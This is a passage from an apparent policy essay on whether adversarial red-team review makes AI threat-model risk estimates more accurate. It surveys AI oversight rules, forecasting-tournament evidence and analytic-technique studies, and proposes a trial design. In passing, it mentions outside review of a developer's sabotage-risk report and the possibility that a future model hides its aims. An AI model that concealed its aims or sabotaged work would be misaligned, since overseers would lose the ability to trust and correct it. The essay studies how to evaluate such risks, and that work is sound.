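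These rules have two gaps. The analysts who wrote an assessment can usually write the alternative to it too, because the directive does not require a separate team. The rules also apply only to the people who write reports, so readers do not have to respond to them. The act and the first version of the directive were both in force by the time of the Abbottabad debate. The president got his red team, but he still had to work out for himself what its estimate meant.

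### What AI rules require

Rules on AI can require outsiders to test a model, challenge the threat model behind the tests, or audit whether the company followed its own procedures. A company with a bad threat model could still pass the tests and the audit. For example, the tests might cover only laboratory advice when the real danger was help with buying materials.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main outside check | Must outsiders challenge the threat model? |
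|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet duties that are in force | Testing the model | No, but the company must justify its reasoning |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Compliance with the company's published rules | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Compliance with the company's published rules | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Compliance with internal controls | No |
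| MONITOR Act | Bill | Testing before release | Not its main purpose |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Testing the model | Not its main purpose |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Not its main purpose, though the evaluators could |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a challenge. It gives companies a way to comply with the duties that the EU's AI Act has placed on the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, which the European Commission has powers to enforce from August 2026. A company that signs the safety chapter must write risk scenarios. It must also let independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The company must tell the Commission why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification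 would fail. An attacking team could start from those conditions. The code treats freedom to challenge decisions about risk as a sign of a healthy company, but it does not require anyone to organise a challenge.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. A large developer must describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new model, report how much those outsiders were involved. A developer could lawfully report that they were hardly involved. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, which gives the company a reason to follow its threat model but not to improve it. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow the Californian law closely, but the act gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report serious incidents and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial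 regulator.

The White House accord is newer and looser. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. However, the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

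An auditor with this job could find every control working and have no reason to ask whether the company was controlling the right things. The accord also allows a broader review. Anthropic describes the pledge as covering "auditors or evaluators" and counts its work with METR, which reviews the company's reasoning as well as its conduct, toward meeting it. Anthropic has also taken on SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Another signatory could meet the same pledge by hiring an ordinary compliance auditor.

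The US government tests models itself, through a centre in the Commerce Department. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, reports more than 40 evaluations, often of models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which is good access for testing. But *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House has no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which threat models it relies on or challenge them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Directive 203 requires intelligence analysis to be independent of political considerations, and a government testing centre needs the same protection if its results are to count as evidence.

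Congress has considered going further. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that one of the bills would require outside audits of advanced AI developers, but none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals from the end of the year. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

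A regulator that can block a model needs its own threat model to decide what counts as dangerous, and that threat model could be as wrong as a company's. Lawmakers could use any of these bills to require that, before setting a threshold, the regulator publish a critique of its threat model by people it did not choose, along with its reply. This would cost little compared with the testing, and it would apply whether the threshold is too strict or too loose.

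### Reporting a split estimate on one page

A report on a disputed threat model should show a minister how large the disagreement is, where it comes from and whether it affects the decision. Here is a one-page version for the power-grid threat, with invented figures. Five panel members agree on every link except one.

| Item | What the minister reads |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within five years, criminals use an AI model to cause a power cut that kills more than 50 people |
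| Main estimate | 0.6% (the median) |
| All five estimates | 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.2% |
| Link that causes the split | Whether intruders in the office network can reach the control machines; estimates run from 5% to 60% |
| Dissent, by the member at 1.2% | "Operators told us their networks are separate. Nobody checked. Contractors reconnect them for convenience." |
| What would settle it | Inspecting 30 operators, which takes three months. The estimate is equally likely to fall to 0.2% or rise to 1.0% |
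| Level at which the decision changes | 0.4% |

The minister can see from the full list that three of the five members' estimates are above the level for action. The row on the disputed link shows that the disagreement is about network cables, not how dangerous AI is in general. The dissenter writes and signs the objection and controls its wording, so nobody can reduce it to "some specialists disagree". If a member at the low end also objects, that objection belongs on the same page.

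The row on what would settle the dispute gives Friedman and Zeckhauser's "responsiveness" in a form the minister can use. Issuing the order now has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 0.6% × $100 billion, or $300 million, and costs $200 million, for an expected net gain of $100 million. If the ministry inspects first, there is a 50% chance that it finds the risk is 0.2% and drops the order, gaining nothing. There is a 50% chance that it finds the risk is 1.0% and issues the order three months late, gaining about $275 million, assuming that the risk is spread evenly over the five years. The average gain is about $137 million, so inspecting first is worth it if the inspections cost less than about $37 million.

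There will often be no such inspection for loss-of-control risks. The disputed link might be whether a future model would hide its aims, and the panel may know of no test that would change anyone's estimate before the decision is due. The page should then read "nothing we know of by March", because a minister who expects better evidence may wait for it. The choice depends on how much the government is willing to pay to guard against a risk its advisers cannot agree on, and the minister should explain that choice in a written reply to the dissenters.

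## Measuring whether adversarial review makes estimates more accurate

A minister who reads that the power-grid threat has a 0.6% chance of happening cannot tell whether the review made that figure more accurate. To learn whether opposing teams improve estimates, researchers would have to take many estimates, some made with the teams and some without, and compare them with what later happened. Hardly anyone has done this for threat models. The nearest evidence comes from intelligence agencies and forecasting tournaments. The agencies have used structured argument for decades but have seldom scored the results. The tournaments score every forecast but mostly test other methods.

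### What counts as more accurate

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as they predict, so that about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance occur. Suppose hackers steal secrets from two of ten AI companies within a year. Ana had given each company a 20% chance of a theft. Ben had given the two victims 60% and the other eight 10%. Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help decide which companies to protect. Ben's do, although he was not confident enough about the victims.

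Rahman and colleagues scored the judges in their debates with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a judge's forecasts. Each error is the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

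- **Ana:** (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.16
- **Ben:** (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 = 0.04

More cautious estimates are not always more accurate. If a critic warns Ben against complacency and he adds ten percentage points to every forecast, his score worsens to 0.05. He does better on the two companies that were robbed but loses more on the eight that were not.

Whether more doubt makes forecasters more accurate depends on whether they were overconfident or underconfident to begin with. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, cite earlier work in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. Moving those forecasts closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the error. A critic who taught the same analysts to doubt themselves more would probably have made them less accurate.

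A better-argued estimate is not always more accurate. Anthropic fixed many of the problems METR found in its first sabotage report, but its risk estimate remained "very low". In the 1976 exercise, a panel that the Senate praised for constructive debate argued for a figure further from the truth.

### Techniques that agencies use but seldom score

American intelligence agencies teach devil's advocacy and Team A/Team B as "structured analytic techniques", which are step-by-step methods for organising or challenging an analysis. Artner, Girven and Bruce found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND report, that no agency they studied routinely measured whether the techniques improved its work. The agencies graded samples of their reports for quality, but the graders did not try to assess whether the judgements had proved right.

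In a small pilot review, Artner and colleagues read 63 publications from 2013 and 2014 and found signs of the techniques in 18: six of 29 from the CIA, four of 14 from the National Intelligence Council, and eight of 20 in a mixed sample from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. These 18 generally considered a wider range of possible futures. Many of the others assumed current trends would continue.

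Considering more possible futures prepares readers for surprises, but it does not necessarily make probability estimates more accurate. Artner and colleagues themselves cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of the technique answer that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers, not to predict.

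Only one of the 29 CIA papers presented a Team A/Team B exercise. It did not explain whether the teams reflected a real disagreement among analysts. It also did not list events that would show which team was right, so the exercise would have been hard to score later.

The sample was too small to represent the agencies' work as a whole, and even a larger one could not have shown whether the techniques themselves improved the reports. Stephen Coulthart's *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* includes a survey of 80 analysts at one agency, a third of whom never used the techniques. Analysts were more likely to use them if they had received training or thought the techniques valuable. Artner and colleagues had heard in nearly all their interviews that many analysts found the techniques too slow, but Coulthart found no significant link between time pressure and use. If trained analysts use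 the techniques more, reports that use them might be better because of the training or because better analysts seek it out. Only random assignment can separate these explanations from the effect of the techniques.

Coulthart also reviewed past research on twelve techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for three, including devil's advocacy. Conflict tended to improve the quality of analysis. This is encouraging for opposing teams, but "quality" can mean things other than accurate probability estimates.

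Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made a more basic criticism in 2018. According to UT Austin's (2017) summary of their paper, they questioned whether the techniques improve analysis when agencies have no reliable way to measure overcorrection. An analyst repeatedly warned about overconfidence may become underconfident, and nobody will notice unless someone checks the analyst's estimates against outcomes.

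Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the main benefit of the techniques is transparent reasoning that analysts can defend, even if they become only slightly more accurate. The techniques also leave a written record, which others can review as events develop and which is needed to score the arguments. But Gustafson also argues that the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement. That is a claim about accuracy, so it needs the kind of evidence that the agencies have not collected. In May 2026, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro were still arguing for combining the techniques with forecasting methods, in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*.

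### A technique tested against a known answer

Researchers have tested "analysis of competing hypotheses" more directly than any other technique. An analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis. The analyst chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it and does not count evidence in favour. A hypothesis with four strong points for it and one strong point against it therefore ranks below one with almost no support and one weak point against it.

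Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use this method or to work however they liked. Each analyst read about a prisoner who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew how large each tribe was and how common twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. From these numbers, the researchers calculated the correct probability that the prisoner belonged to each tribe (8%, 15%, 46% and 31%), assuming that the characteristics were independent.

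| | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought each clue was and how useful it really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The experiment shows that people can get much better at recognising useful evidence without getting better at estimating the probability. In the group that used the method, the analysts who judged the clues best were no more accurate than the rest. The difference in error could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the method did harm.

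Simple arithmetic helped more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four answers to add up to 100%, which cut the average error for all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers across analysts cut it to 9, 61% below the original. But an analyst who ignored all the clues and gave each tribe 25% would have been wrong by only 13.5 points on average, less than the typical analyst even after the adjustment. The average of all 50 did beat that figure, so the analysts had learned something from the clues.

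These analysts had only 14 months' experience on average, and they were given exact numbers, which real intelligence rarely provides. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 people evidence of varying reliability. Together, six experiments on the method show little or no overall benefit and possibly some harm, though parts of it may be useful.

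The bias that the method targets may also be less common than its designers feared. In a study published in 2024, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets did a similar task. About two thirds weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, and about a fifth relied only on supporting evidence. However, none of them had spent months building one of the hypotheses, as people who write a threat model have.

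None of this tests opposing teams directly, because the analysts worked alone, but it is a reason not to assume that a method works just because it makes reasoning more careful.

### Forecasts scored against events

Tournaments have produced better evidence about what improves forecasts. In one that the US intelligence community's research agency began in 2011, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to take a short probability course or not, and to work alone or in teams. They scored the forecasts against world events, and both training and teamwork improved Brier scores. Combining many people's forecasts helped further, especially when the researchers moved the combined figure away from 50%. But the team members worked together and shared what they knew, so we cannot tell from these results what opposing teams would add.

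The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 came closer to an adversarial review. Karger and colleagues reported that superforecasters and specialists argued for four months without changing each other's minds much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%.

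By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about language models' scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

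| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, these averages give Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists. Both are much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The specialists did better, but four questions are weak evidence, especially because someone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would probably have missed all four.

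On climate technology, the specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The specialists also overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this brought them closer to the outcome only on AI. So their better results on AI may reflect general optimism about technology as much as a better understanding of AI.

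Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but the median still did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

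The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The most and least accurate participants gave similar estimates, so a policymaker could not settle which extinction estimate to believe by choosing the best short-term forecasters. However, the accuracy ranking is imprecise because it rests on only 38 questions, many of them about slow trends or unlikely events, and this could hide a weak relationship.

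The record therefore gives no good reason to trust either group's figure for 2100 over the other's, but it does give a reason to distrust low estimates of AI risk that depend on slow progress. It doesn't count against a superforecaster who thinks AI will be very capable but easy to control, because none of the four questions was about control. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

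### Why catastrophes cannot supply the score

Waiting for catastrophes would not show whether adversarial review makes estimates more accurate, even if the world could survive repeated ones. For example, if a disaster has a true chance of 2% a year, waiting would not settle whether a forecaster who always says 2% is more accurate than one who always says 1%.

In a year without the disaster, the squared errors are 0.0004 for the first forecaster and 0.0001 for the second, so the wrong forecaster does better by 0.0003. In a year with the disaster, the squared errors are 0.9604 and 0.9801, and the right forecaster does better by 0.0197. The right forecaster's average advantage is:

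0.02 × 0.0197 − 0.98 × 0.0003 = 0.0001

The wrong forecaster therefore has the better score in 98 years out of 100, and the right one catches up only when disaster strikes. The advantage takes one of two values that are 0.02 apart, so its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies, is:

0.02 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.0028

This is 28 times the average advantage. Over n independent questions, the standard deviation of the average shrinks to 0.0028 ÷ √n. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, researchers need the average advantage to be 2.8 times that figure (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). This gives:

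n = (2.8 × 0.0028 ÷ 0.0001)² = 78.4² ≈ 6,150

At one question a year, the comparison would take about 6,150 years and include about 123 disasters. It would still need about 5,000 questions with a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes about rare events more heavily than the Brier score does, so the choice of score is not the main problem.

Ordinary events are much easier to score. If one forecaster gives the true probability p and another is wrong by d, the same steps give:

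n ≈ 31.4 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For events with a 30% chance, researchers would need about 165 questions to detect an error of 20 percentage points and about 660 to detect an error of 10. A study of opposing teams therefore has to use questions like these or find another way to measure whether the teams were right.

### A trial with sixty threat models

A trial could use three measures that do not require a catastrophe. The design and numbers here are only illustrative. Researchers would collect sixty short threat models, each covering one pathway, and randomly assign twenty to each of three procedures:

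- **Ordinary review:** colleagues comment on the draft.
- **Devil's advocate:** one person has the job of attacking it.
- **Opposing teams:** one team that thinks the estimate is too low and another that thinks it is too high attack the draft, and its authors defend it.

Every procedure would get the same total working time, perhaps twenty person-days per threat model, including the authors' replies. Otherwise the opposing teams might do better just by working longer. The authors would record a probability for each link and for the whole pathway before and after the review.

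The researchers would get the quickest measure by planting ten errors in a copy of each draft before the review. They might double a link's probability, ignore a condition that affects two links, or count two tests with the same flaw as separate evidence. The errors would make the risk look too high in half the drafts and too low in the other half, so a procedure that only pushed estimates upward would do badly. A separate panel that did not know which procedure produced each review would count both the errors found and the objections to things that were correct, so that a team could not score well by objecting to everything.

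Planted errors can also test whether review makes the final estimate more accurate. Suppose an author's estimate is 1%, and the planted errors raise it to 3%. A review that brings it back to about 1% has worked. If the teams find most of the errors but raise the estimate to 5%, they have made it less accurate, even though the argument has improved. This test assumes that the original 1% was reasonable.

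Twenty drafts per procedure would be enough to detect a large difference in the share of errors found. If ordinary review finds 40% and opposing teams find 60%, and the share typically varies by 20 percentage points from draft to draft, each group needs:

2 × (2.8 × 20 ÷ 20)² ≈ 16 drafts

The second measure would use near-term indicators, which are events within a year that bear on a link in the pathway. For the power-grid threat, one indicator might be whether a public AI model completes a particular simulated attack. Ten such questions per threat model would give each group 200. By the earlier formula, that would probably be enough if opposing teams corrected 20-point errors in the original estimates, but far too few if they corrected 10-point errors. Many of the answers would also depend on how fast AI improved that year, as they did in the persuasion tournament, so the 200 questions would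 provide less information than 200 independent ones.

Finally, after two years, a panel would list the factual mistakes that had come to light in the original threat models and check which ones each review had caught. Anthropic's first answer to METR about pressure on its model's reasoning is a real example of this kind of mistake. The panel should search equally hard for mistakes in all sixty threat models, because famous ones would otherwise receive more corrections than obscure ones.

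| Measure | Result after | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | A few months | Mistakes that the organisers did not think of planting, and pathways that nobody has imagined |
| Near-term indicators | One year | Small improvements, and links that cannot be observed before a catastrophe |
| Later corrections | Two years or more | Mistakes that nobody has discovered, including those the whole field shares |

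The reviews would take 1,200 person-days. Preparing the drafts and questions might take another 300, and two full-time organisers about 450. At $1,000 a day, the trial would cost about $1.95 million, roughly what researchers spent to test whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory. It would also take experts' time for practice cases, and the researchers running it would have to make sure no ministry relied on a draft with planted errors.

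None of these measures can show directly that a 1% estimate of catastrophe is better than a 2% one. A procedure might improve forecasts about next year without improving forecasts about 2100. The planted errors are the best part of the trial to run first, because the answers are known and the results come quickly. A pilot with twelve drafts, six for ordinary review and six for opposing teams, would need about 300 person-days besides the organisers' time. It could reliably detect only a gap of about 32 percentage points or more in the share of errors found, so a result with no significant difference would not be a good reason for a ministry to give up on opposing teams.
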